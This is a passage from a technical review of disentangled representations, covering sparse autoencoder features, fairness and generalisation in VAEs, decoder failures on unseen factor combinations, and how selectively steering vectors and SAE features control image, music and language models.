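Leask and colleagues make the first reading testable by defining canonical units as unique, complete and atomic. To test completeness, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A feature that lowered the error was new to the smaller SAE, while one that raised it duplicated something already there. They found that small dictionaries are incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE for GPT-2, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 features, including one that responded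 to the phrase "make sure".

To test whether features are atomic, they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large one. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and being able to divide a direction this way does not show that the language model builds it from those parts.

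The stable core is the best evidence for the first reading. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although many still received convincing automatic descriptions. Stability therefore reflects something the language model learned in training, but a convincing description does not show that a feature was learned.

A feature can be reproducible without being one of the model's own units. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls reproducibility a "bare minimum", since two different accounts of the same mechanism can't both be right. But all the SAEs in a seed study share a training objective and width, so a feature can also recur across runs because the objective imposes it. For example, a "blue square" feature could appear in every run even if the model represented colour and shape separately.

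The second reading therefore fits complete dictionaries better, while there is better evidence that individual features reflect the model when they recur across seeds, widths and types of SAE. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths and choose one that suits the task. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, kept the most reproducible ones and briefly retrained the resulting SAE, which explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. This makes a dictionary more consistent, but the researcher still has to choose its size.

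## Does disentanglement improve learning and generalisation?

Researchers hoped that disentangled representations would help models learn from fewer examples, make fairer predictions and generalise better to new data. In a large comparison of VAEs, Locatello and colleagues found no reliable gain in sample efficiency, but they tested only the prediction of single factors. Other studies, mostly from 2019 to 2021, used harder tasks and looked at other benefits. Several found that better-disentangled encoders performed better, but this doesn't establish that disentanglement was the reason.

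### Modularity or usable information

A representation with a high disentanglement score may also contain more information about the factors, or contain it in a form that is easier to use. Noise lowers most of the scores even when each code depends on a single factor, so a high score partly reflects low noise. Any learner benefits from less noisy codes, whether or not they are modular.

van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, raise this problem themselves. DCI disentanglement (D), SAP and MIG may all reward explicitness, because they depend on how much the codes reveal about the factors' values. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are less exposed, because they concern only which factor was held fixed.

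A clean test of disentanglement would change how the information in a representation is arranged without changing how much there is. The cell-microscopy experiment with ICA did this by rotating a fixed set of codes, and decision trees performed slightly better as a result. Most other studies compare encoders from separate training runs, which can differ in both the arrangement and the amount of information.

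### Abstract visual reasoning

van Steenkiste and colleagues built puzzles similar to Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of images with the last one missing, plus six possible answers. In every row, between one and three factors stay constant. All the objects in a row might have the same colour, for example. The solver has to work out from the two complete rows which factors these are, then pick the image that continues the pattern.

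They trained 360 VAEs on images from modified versions of dSprites and Shapes3D, and ten reasoning networks on the codes of each VAE, 3,600 in all. During the first 20,000 training steps, the networks' accuracy correlated strongly with the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores of their encoders, slightly less strongly with D, and only weakly with MIG and SAP. By 100,000 steps, the strong correlation had disappeared, as networks with entangled codes had largely caught up.

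"Few samples" is relative here. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so the early advantage lasted for about 640,000 puzzles. Disentangled codes made learning faster, but the experiment provides little evidence about learning from a handful of examples.

Reconstruction error partly controls for how much information the codes contain. Most of the VAEs reconstructed their images well, and early in training the error predicted accuracy much less well than disentanglement did, although later in training it was the better predictor. The amount of information therefore doesn't explain the early advantage. The scores least tied to explicitness were the best predictors, which also counts against the rival explanation. But a low reconstruction error shows only that a nonlinear decoder can use the codes, so differences in explicitness could still account for part of the effect.

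*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the test on Shapes3D with encoders trained on pairs of related images, and again found a benefit only at small sample sizes. The evidence for this benefit is that encoders with a lower reconstruction loss did better. But a lower loss can mean more informative codes as well as more disentangled ones, so the result confirms the pattern without showing that disentanglement caused it.

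### Fairness

Predictions can be unfair even when the target and the sensitive attribute are independent. Suppose an encoder returns only A + B, where A is a disc's position and B is its brightness. The best guess of the position is then (A + B)/2, so discs with a brightness of 2 get an average predicted position of 1, although their true average is 0. If the encoder instead returns A + N, where N is independent noise with variance 1, the best guess is (A + N)/2, which is equally accurate but does not depend on brightness. Modularity can therefore make predictions fairer without making them more accurate.

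To see whether this happens in trained models, Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, reused the 12,600 VAEs from the earlier comparison. They took every pair of factors and treated one as the target and the other as the sensitive attribute. Boosted trees learned to predict the target from 10,000 labelled examples, without seeing the sensitive attribute. The unfairness of the predictions ŷ is

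(1/|S|) Σₛ TV(p(ŷ), p(ŷ | s)),

where s runs over the |S| values of the sensitive attribute, and TV, the total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Unfairness is 0 if the predictions have the same distribution for every value of s.

It reached 0.15 to 0.25 on five of the seven data sets. On all seven, encoders with higher disentanglement scores tended to be fairer. This correlation was strongest for D, and only Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score did not correlate consistently with fairness.

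More disentangled encoders also allowed more accurate predictions, which could explain why they were fairer. To compare encoders of similar accuracy, Locatello and colleagues took each encoder's disentanglement and unfairness scores and subtracted the average scores of the five encoders closest to it in accuracy. The correlations became weaker but mostly held. They did not hold for the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores on Shapes3D, for D, MIG and SAP on SmallNORB, or for the modularity score.

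This is the most direct control for usable information in these VAE studies, but it may be too strict. Boosted trees split on one code at a time, so some of the accuracy that the adjustment removes may come from modularity. Of the scores, the modularity score rewards information least and showed the least benefit. Either information matters more than the results for the other scores suggest, or the modularity score works poorly on trained encoders.

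Accuracy and fairness were closely linked in practice. Locatello and colleagues found that the encoder that predicted the target most accurately also gave fairer predictions than a random encoder 84.2% of the time. A user could choose an encoder this way without recording the sensitive attribute.

### Transfer to new colours and real photographs

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, used a harder scene, in which a robot finger pushes a cube around a stage and sometimes blocks it from view. They rendered a million images that varied in seven factors, took 1,809 photographs of the real robot, and trained 1,080 β-VAEs on the rendered images. Half of the models learned from pairs of images that differed in one factor. Of these models, 29% had a D above 0.99, while the models trained without pairs remained entangled.

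The transfer test trained predictors on the codes of some images and tested them on the codes of other images. In one version, every cube was red in training and had one of seven other colours in the test. The predictors had to recover all the factors except colour. As long as the encoder had seen all the colours during its own training, higher disentanglement was correlated with lower error. The correlation was strong for boosted trees and mild for neural networks, which seemed to benefit only from very high disentanglement.

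The disc example shows why trees benefit more. Suppose every disc in training has average brightness, so B = 0. Both rotated codes then equal A/√2, and w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ predicts A exactly whenever w₁ + w₂ = √2. Only equal weights remain correct when the brightness changes, and a neural network may or may not find them. A tree that relies on the first code alone will place a disc with B = 2 two units too far to the right. With aligned codes, the brightness code never varies in training, so the tree never splits on it. The rotated codes contain all the information and are perfectly explicit, so the tree's error comes only from their lack of modularity.

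The two explanations are harder to separate in the robot experiment, because D and MIG also correlated strongly with the accuracy of trees on familiar images. SAP and the modularity score did not reflect differences in disentanglement that were visible in the decoded images, so the modularity score's failure in the fairness study is less worrying.

The benefit was smaller when the inputs were also new to the encoder. The correlation was weaker for cube colours absent from the encoder's training data, and "minor at best" for real photographs. Adding noise to the encoder's training images helped considerably in both cases, but made no difference when the colours were familiar. With noise, predictors trained on rendered images located the cube in photographs with an average error below 5% along each axis.

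### Correlated training data

The robot images contained some correlated factors, because the finger cannot pass through the cube. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* studied correlation systematically with 4,260 models. In one version of Shapes3D, for example, larger objects appeared at larger viewing angles. The table gives an entanglement score, which is higher when two factors are harder to separate by their codes, for the correlated pair and for the median of the other pairs:

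| Data set | Pair | Strong correlation | Medium | Weak | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Correlated | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D | Others | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites | Correlated | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites | Others | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D | Correlated | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| MPI3D | Others | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The effect was large on Shapes3D and modest elsewhere. In the model with the highest D under strong correlation, one code followed size and angle as they rose together, and another followed departures from that pattern, much like the rotated disc codes. Unfairness between the two factors also rose with their correlation. A little supervision helped. Fitting a linear regression to 100 labelled images reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and training on pairs that differed in one factor often gave a perfect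 D, even though the two factors stayed correlated across the pairs.

The same entangled model could still reconstruct large objects at small viewing angles, a combination with effectively zero probability in its training data. Its codes for familiar images formed a slanted grid, and its codes for the new images continued that grid. This is only one model, inspected by eye, but it shows that a network can handle new combinations of factors without disentangling them.

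### Unseen combinations of known factors

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, concluded that disentangled representations do not support the more difficult forms of generalisation. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, described the ability of disentangled models to handle new combinations of factors as extremely limited.

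*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) used classifiers to test for the same problem. It withheld certain combinations of shape and size, then asked classifiers trained on VAE codes to recognise them. Accuracy was generally low and often no better than guessing. Every model was accurate on randomly chosen test images, so the codes did contain usable information about shape and size, and the failure was caused by the new combinations.

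*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) widened the comparison to 17 approaches and more than 2,000 models, including ordinary supervised networks and networks pretrained on large image collections. Each model trained on about 30% of the possible combinations of factors, then predicted the factors of test images. These images contained unseen combinations, values between those in training, or values outside the training range.

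Performance fell sharply on the MPI3D photographs but only slightly for new combinations on a set of generated faces, and models often handled new combinations on Shapes3D. Schott and colleagues suspect that the fixed layout of Shapes3D helped, since a network can read the wall colour from the same spot in every image. When a single factor went beyond its training range, the models' predictions for it shifted towards the training average, but their predictions for the other factors were usually still correct.

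Among the VAEs and related models, D had a correlation of 0.63 with the R² of the predictions. This is weaker support for disentanglement than it appears, because Schott and colleagues computed D on test images as well as training images. An encoder that scrambles new combinations therefore gets a lower D, so part of the correlation comes from how D was computed. The disentanglement methods also did worse overall than the supervised networks.

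Schott and colleagues then replaced the learned codes with the true factors, in some runs with their signs reversed, and R² was at least 0.99 on every test. The predictor could therefore generalise when it received correct codes, so the earlier errors came from the encoders. An encoder can separate the factors perfectly on its training images and still return the wrong codes for a new combination of factors. Identifiability theorems don't rule this out, because their guarantees cover only the distribution of the training data.

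### Why a decoder can fail with perfect codes

In *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Montero, Bowers and colleagues distinguished two possible causes of failure in generative models. The encoder may place a new combination of factors in the wrong region of the code space, or the decoder may produce the wrong image from the right codes.

A decoder can fail in this way because training does not determine its output for missing combinations. Let g be the correct decoder and h any function that is zero for every combination in the training data. The decoders g and g + h have the same training error, and the encoder's disentanglement score is the same with either. Something other than the codes must lead training to g rather than g + h.

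A preference for adding up separate effects is enough to generalise to new combinations of some factors. Wall colour and floor colour change different pixels, so a decoder can learn each effect separately and add them. But position and brightness interact. Suppose the training images show a dim disc on the left, a dim disc on the right and a bright disc on the left, where dim discs have intensity 1 and bright discs have intensity 3. To draw a bright disc on the right, an additive decoder starts with the dim disc on the right and adds the difference between the bright and dim discs on the left. This produces a disc of intensity 1 on the right and another of intensity 2 on the left.

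Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, observed a similar failure in trained networks. They gave a decoder the exact coordinates x and y, encoded by separate units, and trained it to draw a blurred spot at that location. The training data included every value of x and every value of y but no spots in a central square. Given coordinates inside the square, the decoder drew several spots. Its output was roughly the sum of memorised images with the right x and memorised images with the right y.

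A blurred spot requires multiplication, because a pixel at (u, v) should have the brightness

exp(−(u − x)²/2s²) · exp(−(v − y)²/2s²),

where s is the spot's width. Each factor of this product describes a stripe, and the spot is where the stripes cross. Liang and colleagues also measured whether changes in x and y had perpendicular effects on the activity of each layer. In a perfect decoder they would still be perpendicular in the finished image, but in the trained networks this separation declined from layer to layer.

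Two changes let the decoder fill the gap. The first gave each coordinate value its own learned image and penalised complicated images, which led the network to represent coordinates as stripes. The second added images of stripes to the training data. A network trained only on stripes drew crosses at new locations, and a few spots from outside the gap taught it to draw spots inside it as well. The number of images needed to reach 90% accuracy grew with the cube of the image width when training on spots alone, but only in proportion to the width with stripes.

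These remedies require knowing the factors and drawing each one separately, which is easy for coordinates but harder for, say, facial expression and lighting. Liang and colleagues also tested only small networks on simple images. They suggest that attention in transformers may already favour factored processing, but say its effect on new combinations is an open question.

Recent work has not settled whether disentanglement improves generalisation. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes the relationship between disentanglement and compositionality as still debated, and notes that Montero and colleagues studied only unsupervised models and models that reserve a group of codes for each object. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) also describes the relationship as unclear, and focuses on factors that interact. Its network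 stores each value with its role, such as "yellow" with "colour", and has built-in operations for retrieving and combining these pairs. To report the shape of the yellow object, the network first finds the object whose colour is yellow and then reads its shape.

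## What must a representation satisfy for its parts to work as separate controls?

Control means changing one factor of the output by a chosen amount while leaving the other factors alone. *Is Disentanglement enough?* (Pati and Lerch, 2021) defines it similarly for music generators, as the ability to manipulate attributes selectively, independently and predictably. Predicting factors only requires reading the codes, but editing an image or a melody requires changing them and relying on the decoder to produce the right output.

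### Side effects and range

Raising the first rotated code of the disc by 1 moves the disc by about 0.71 and brightens it by the same amount. Raising both codes by 0.71 moves the disc by 1 and leaves its brightness unchanged. The representation therefore allows separate control of position, but only by changing both codes together.

The two split codes for position have no such side effects, but each covers only one side of the centre. Modularity determines whether a code has side effects, and compactness determines whether one code can cover a factor's whole range.

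Trained models also spread factors over several codes. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) trained a β-VAE with 24 codes on Shapes3D and found that two codes together determined the floor colour. For another pair of codes, moving in a straight line from one image to another produced blurry, unrealistic shadows halfway. A curved path that stayed close to the codes of real images avoided these shadows.

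*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) divides disentanglement into two properties that distinguish these cases. A code is restricted to a factor if changing the code alone changes no other factor. It is consistent with a factor if holding the code fixed also holds the factor fixed, even when the other codes change. The code "how far right" is restricted to position but not consistent with it, because the code stays at 0 while a disc moves around left of the centre.

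Even a code with both properties may need calibration, since equal steps in a nonlinear code such as A³ move the disc unequal distances.

### What a linear mixture does to steering vectors

The side effects of the rotated codes are a case of a general result. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, derive it for language models whose activations are a linear function Mc of their concepts. Here c lists the concept values, and column Mₖ of the matrix M is the direction for concept k. Adding λMₖ to the activations gives

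Mc + λMₖ = M(c + λeₖ),

where eₖ has a 1 in place k and zeros elsewhere. Only concept k changes, so Mₖ is a steering vector for it.

Now suppose that a method recovers the concepts only up to an invertible linear mixture L, so that its directions are the columns of ML instead of M. Adding the k-th of these gives

Mc + MLeₖ = M(c + Σⱼ Lⱼₖ eⱼ).

Each concept j changes by Lⱼₖ, so one learned vector can change every concept at once. For the rotated disc codes, every entry of L is 0.71 or −0.71. If recovery is instead up to permutation and scaling, each column of L has only one non-zero entry, so each learned vector changes only one concept. The user still has to find out which one, for example by steering with the vector and reading the text the model generates.

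This matters because a language model's predictions determine its last layer only up to such a mixture. A researcher can undo the mixture with pairs of activations that differ in a single concept, but needs these pairs for every concept.

### Sparse shift autoencoders

Joshi and colleagues propose a sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) that works with less informative pairs, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". These texts involve about five concepts each but differ only in the opening adjective, the colour and the texture. The SSAE takes the difference between the two texts' activations as input. An affine encoder turns this difference into a list of concept changes, and an affine decoder rebuilds the difference from the list.

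Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average number of non-zero changes within a limit. In practice, the limit applies to the sum of the changes' absolute values, which is easier to optimise. Nobody has to label which concepts differ. As with paired images, sparsity helps find the right axes because mixing them spreads a single change over several codes.

The guarantee rests on five assumptions:

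- The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The directions of the concepts that vary within pairs are linearly independent, so there can't be more of these concepts than dimensions.
- The changes in the data span all of those directions.
- For every concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes in each of the other concepts.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously.

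The fourth assumption rules out concepts that always change together. It allows correlated concepts, and even data in which all but one of the concepts change in every pair.

Under these assumptions, the SSAE recovers the changes up to permutation and scaling, provided the limit equals the true average number of changed concepts. Perfect reconstruction alone determines the changes up to a linear mixture. Any mixture that does more than reorder and rescale the concepts raises the average number of non-zero changes above the limit. Each column of the decoder is therefore a steering vector for one concept.

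Some of these conditions are hard to check. For ordinary text, nobody knows how many concepts change on average, or how many can vary at all. Some changes, such as a switch from English to French, may not come in a continuous range of sizes.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on last-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. The table gives the MCC for Gemma, where the first four data sets consist of simple word pairs:

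| Data set | SSAE | Best ordinary SAE | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Two concepts, either or both changing | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Short biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

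SSAEs beat ordinary SAEs on every data set, though on the refusal set the lead is well within the spread between runs. The large lead for correlated concepts is the best evidence for the theory. The language and gender sets are weaker tests because only one concept varies, so there is no other concept to mix it with. On the four real-world sets, probes trained with labels did better than SSAEs.

Steering vectors were generally more accurate when MCC was higher. Accuracy here is the cosine similarity between a steering vector and the true change in activations when one concept changes. But when the SSAE had more codes than there were varying concepts, steering accuracy rose while MCC fell substantially, so MCC is an unreliable guide to control in that case.

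The SSAE's vector for switching from English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. Vectors from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines on the household words. In generated text, an SSAE vector for gender produced mostly female pronouns at a lower strength than a published SAE's feature needed. Only pronouns were counted, so we don't know whether the rest of the text stayed the same.

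### Reading a factor and changing it

Separate control depends on two conditions that are easy to confuse. The encoder must give each factor its own code, and the decoder, or the later layers of a language model, must change only that factor when the code changes. A single code can meet either condition without the other. Take the codes A and B − A for the disc's position and brightness:

| Code | Depends on | Effect of raising it by 1 |
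|---|---|---|
| A | Position only | Moves the disc by 1 and brightens it by 1 |
| B − A | Position and brightness | Brightens the disc by 1 |

The first code measures position perfectly, but raising it also brightens the disc, because the decoder computes brightness as the sum of the two codes. The second code mixes both factors, yet changing it changes only brightness. To move the disc without brightening it, one has to raise the first code by 1 and lower the second by 1. The direction for reading position is therefore (1, 0), and the direction for changing it is (1, −1).

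Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, use changes of coordinates to explain how steering vectors differ from probes. If an invertible matrix T maps every activation h to Th, a steering vector v becomes Tv. A probe w, which reads a concept as the weighted sum w·h, has to become (T⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. Steering vectors and probes are therefore different kinds of object, even though they have the same number of entries, and converting one into the other requires choosing how to measure lengths and angles.

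The conflict disappears if the whole representation is disentangled. Shu and colleagues prove that if every code is restricted to its own factor, then every code is also consistent with its factor, and vice versa. Checking only one code is not enough, nor is checking only the encoder when the decoder does not invert it exactly.

Most disentanglement scores use only the encoder. Leeb and colleagues include the decoder by changing one code, decoding the result and encoding it again. If h(c) is the list of codes after this round trip, the response of code k to a change in code j is

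Mⱼₖ² = ½ E[(hₖ(c with cⱼ redrawn) − hₖ(c))²].

With labels, they can restrict the changes to those that a single factor would cause, and measure how far each code drives each factor. In their β-VAE, DCI linked code 4 to the "scale" factor. Interventions showed that code 20 mainly drove scale and also affected code 4, whereas changing code 4 had no significant effect on code 20. Code 4 was thus informative about scale without being its main control. The method misses any change in the image that the encoder does not detect.

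The same gap appears in language models. A common way to steer is to add a probe's weights to the activations, which Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call a type mismatch. For the last layer, they propose small steps Δh that solve

Cov(g) Δh = εw,

where w is the probe, ε is the step size and Cov(g) is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's current predictions. They prove that, among all activations with a given probe reading, the closest to the original in its predictions lies on this path, if a closest one exists. When they steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs to third-person verbs, this method shifted probability from "maintain" to "maintains", whereas adding the probe also raised the unrelated token "to".

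In earlier layers, control also depends on which directions the rest of the network uses. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, write the effect of a small push on a concept as a product of three quantities:

- how much the push changes the output at all;
- how readily the concept's words can gain probability in that context;
- how well the change in output matches those words.

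In four models, the output was sensitive to a median of only about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the dimensions, and these directions varied with the context. A probe can therefore find a direction that later layers largely ignore. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, for the same reason, many different vectors can have the same effect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that the best probe direction was not the best steering direction for truthfulness or sentiment in any of three models. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) similarly distinguishes features that mainly capture patterns in the input from features that mainly affect the output.

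### Controls in image generators

A latent traversal tests the decoder directly by varying one code at a time and inspecting the decoded images. *Deep Music Analogy Via Latent Representation Disentanglement* (2019) notes that in unsupervised models it is also used to find out what a code means, since training does not assign meanings in advance.

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) builds part of this test into training. A generator makes images from random codes, and a second network tries to distinguish these images from real ones. InfoGAN adds a reward for mutual information between a few of the codes and the image, which an auxiliary network estimates by predicting those codes from the image. The resulting codes separated pose from lighting in rendered images and captured hairstyle, glasses and emotion in face photographs.

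The reward ensures that a code has a visible effect, but not that the effect is limited to one factor. An auxiliary network could recover the rotated disc codes from an image just as well as the aligned ones. Any preference for separate factors must come from elsewhere, such as the generator's architecture or the distribution of the codes.

StyleGAN, a later image generator, first converts its random input into an intermediate code, in a space called W, and then draws the image. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) found W easier to edit than the original input space, especially for large changes. But moving along the age direction in W also added glasses. Subtracting the part of the age direction that lies along the glasses direction hardly helped. The two directions were already almost perpendicular, but perpendicular directions in the code space can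 still have overlapping effects on the image.

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) changed single channels of the style parameters that StyleGAN2 applies inside the network when generating an image. They found many channels that each controlled one local attribute. They also introduced a score, Attribute Dependency, that measures how much an edit changes other attributes. By this score, the channels had fewer side effects than earlier controls. A network may therefore contain good controls even if its usual input codes are entangled.

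To edit a real photograph, one must first find a code that reproduces it. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) reports that codes closer to W are easier to edit but reproduce the photograph less exactly. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) also reports that fitting a code for more steps improves the reconstruction but makes editing harder, perhaps because the code overfits that one image. Editing depends on how the decoder behaves at nearby codes, which an accurate reconstruction from a single code does not show.

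### Controls in music generators

Pati and Lerch directly tested whether disentanglement is enough for control. They trained VAEs on two-bar melodies generated from nine known attributes, including scale, octave and the rhythm of each bar. They used three kinds of supervision, each assigning one code to each attribute. I-VAE trains a linear classifier on each code, S2-VAE matches each code to its attribute's numerical value, and AR-VAE ties each code to its attribute by comparing the melodies in a batch.

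I-VAE, S2-VAE and AR-VAE had similar disentanglement scores and reproduced melodies with over 90% accuracy. Pati and Lerch took 1,024 melodies, varied one code at a time and recorded which attributes of the decoded melodies changed. I-VAE and S2-VAE changed the intended attribute much more selectively than AR-VAE. An unsupervised β-VAE was the least selective, changing several attributes at once.

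Plots of the encoded melodies showed clearly separated attribute values for all three supervised methods, so the difference came from the decoders. Changing AR-VAE's code for scale sometimes left the scale of the decoded melody unchanged. In one I-VAE example, the decoder produced only 5 of the 28 possible rhythms, in a different order from the encoder's. I-VAE's effect was fairly selective, but it was hard to predict because the classifier does not require the values to be in any particular order.

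Some codes also decoded to melodies with attribute values that the training data did not contain, such as notes from none of the three scales. Pati and Lerch call the regions of code space where this happens holes. They sampled 10,000 points from each model's code space and measured the share that decoded to valid values, averaged over attributes. The share was 0.54 for S2-VAE, 0.45 for I-VAE and 0.24 for AR-VAE. Training had not determined what the decoder does in these regions, as with unseen combinations of factors.

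This is strong evidence that a good encoder does not guarantee control, although it comes from short artificial melodies. Scale was the hardest attribute to control, and it often changed when the user varied a code for another attribute.

Separating the factors in the encoder is still a problem for recorded music. Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues tested three audio models in *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation* (2026). Each model has one group of codes for timbre and another for structure, such as pitch and rhythm. They trained a classifier on one group, then on both, to see whether the second group contained information that belonged in the first. For one model, adding the timbre codes to the structure codes raised accuracy at recognising chord types from 46% to 77%. In all three models, the timbre codes also contained information about tempo.

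Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that disentanglement is necessary but not sufficient for control, because the decoder must also keep the factors separate. Their experiments measured only the codes, so they do not test the claim about the decoder. Disentanglement is also not necessary for a single control, since the code B − A changes only the disc's brightness even though the code depends on both factors. It is necessary if every code has to work as a control on its own.

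## Do disentangled features steer language models selectively?

In most steering experiments, researchers pick one concept, steer one feature and check whether the concept appears in the output. This can show that a feature works, but not that steering it leaves other concepts unchanged. Measuring selectivity requires steering each feature and tracking many concepts. Mueller and colleagues did this in the study that found each property of a sentence spread over about ten features.

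### Four concepts in generated sentences

Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. Each sentence is labeled for four concepts, which have eleven values in total: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). With the grammar, they could also correlate two values in the training data, such as science and positive sentiment, while keeping all the concepts independent in the test data.

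They trained three types of SAE on a middle layer of Pythia-70M and of Gemma-2-2B: ReLU, TopK and SpADE, which activates features according to their distance from the input. They also trained sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) on differences in last-layer activations between randomly paired sentences. For comparison, they used supervised linear probes and published SAEs trained on ordinary text.

Among the correlational scores, DCI disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every type of SAE, but completeness was low. The MCC was well below that of the probes, though the MCC of SSAEs stayed steady even when the two values were completely correlated in training. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering one feature would not disturb other concepts, but might have too little effect on its target because several features share each concept.

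### Off-target effects

For each value, the experimenters chose the feature whose activity correlated with it most. They set this feature to five times its maximum in the training data and used probes on the last layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed. Let Sᵢⱼ be the size of the change in value j when the feature for value i is steered. Then

selectivity of feature i = Sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ

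independence of value i = Sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ Sⱼᵢ.

Both sums leave out every value of i's concept, since making "science" more likely has to make "fantasy" less likely. Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its target with its effects on other concepts. Independence compares the feature's effect on its target with the effects that features for other concepts have on that target. Both ratios can exceed 1. A selectivity of 1 means that the target changes as much as all the off-target values combined.

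The table gives the mean selectivity for each type of SAE, with the highest value for any single feature in brackets:

| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
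| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Every mean was below 1, so off-target effects typically added up to more than the effect on the target. Even the best feature exceeded 1 in only two of the twelve cases. Mean independence was similarly low, between 0.23 and 0.76. Stronger correlation in the training data had no consistent effect, so it does not seem to be the main cause. SSAEs were no more selective than TopK SAEs, despite their theoretical guarantee. This comparison is imperfect because the two were trained on different layers.

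The ratio is stricter than it looks because it adds up the changes in all the off-target values. A feature for "science" has seven of these, so a selectivity of 0.5 means that each changes, on average, about 29% as much as the target. An off-target concept with two values, such as voice, also counts twice, because making "passive" more likely makes "active" less likely. The target therefore usually changed more than any one of the other values. Adding concepts to the list would lower the ratio, so figures from studies with different lists are not directly comparable.

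The study's sentences are also much less varied than ordinary text, and it covers only four categorical concepts and two small models. Mueller and colleagues checked that the probes for one concept performed at chance on the others, but only on unsteered sentences. Setting a feature to five times its usual maximum may produce activations on which the probes are less reliable.

### Additive effects

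Features could be unselective because they interfere with one another. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features separately, adding up the changes and comparing the sum with the result of steering both at once. They call features disjoint if the two agree. The R² between predicted and actual changes was 0.98 to 1.00 for every type of SAE and both models, so there was almost no interaction. (The strengths in this test ranged from 0.1 to 5, so most of the variation to be predicted came simply from how hard the features were pushed. Small interactions could still have gone unnoticed.)

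The rotated disc codes have additive effects but are not selective. Each code changes position and brightness equally, and the effect of raising both codes is exactly the sum of their separate effects. An additivity test would therefore give these codes an R² of 1. That result would show that the decoder responds linearly, but not that each code has only one effect.

Because the effects are additive, side effects are predictable, and one could in principle cancel them by steering several features at once, just as raising both rotated codes together moves the disc without brightening it. Mueller and colleagues did not try this. It would require measuring each feature's effect on each concept, so it could remove only the side effects that someone had thought to measure.

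### Features that detect and features that control

The features in the main experiment were chosen because they detected a concept, which may be the wrong criterion. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found little overlap between the features that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, which contain information about the input as well as information used to produce later output. A feature that detects the passive voice can help with reconstruction even if later layers hardly use it. Arad and colleagues therefore proposed an output score, which rates a feature by how intervening on it changes the model's output.

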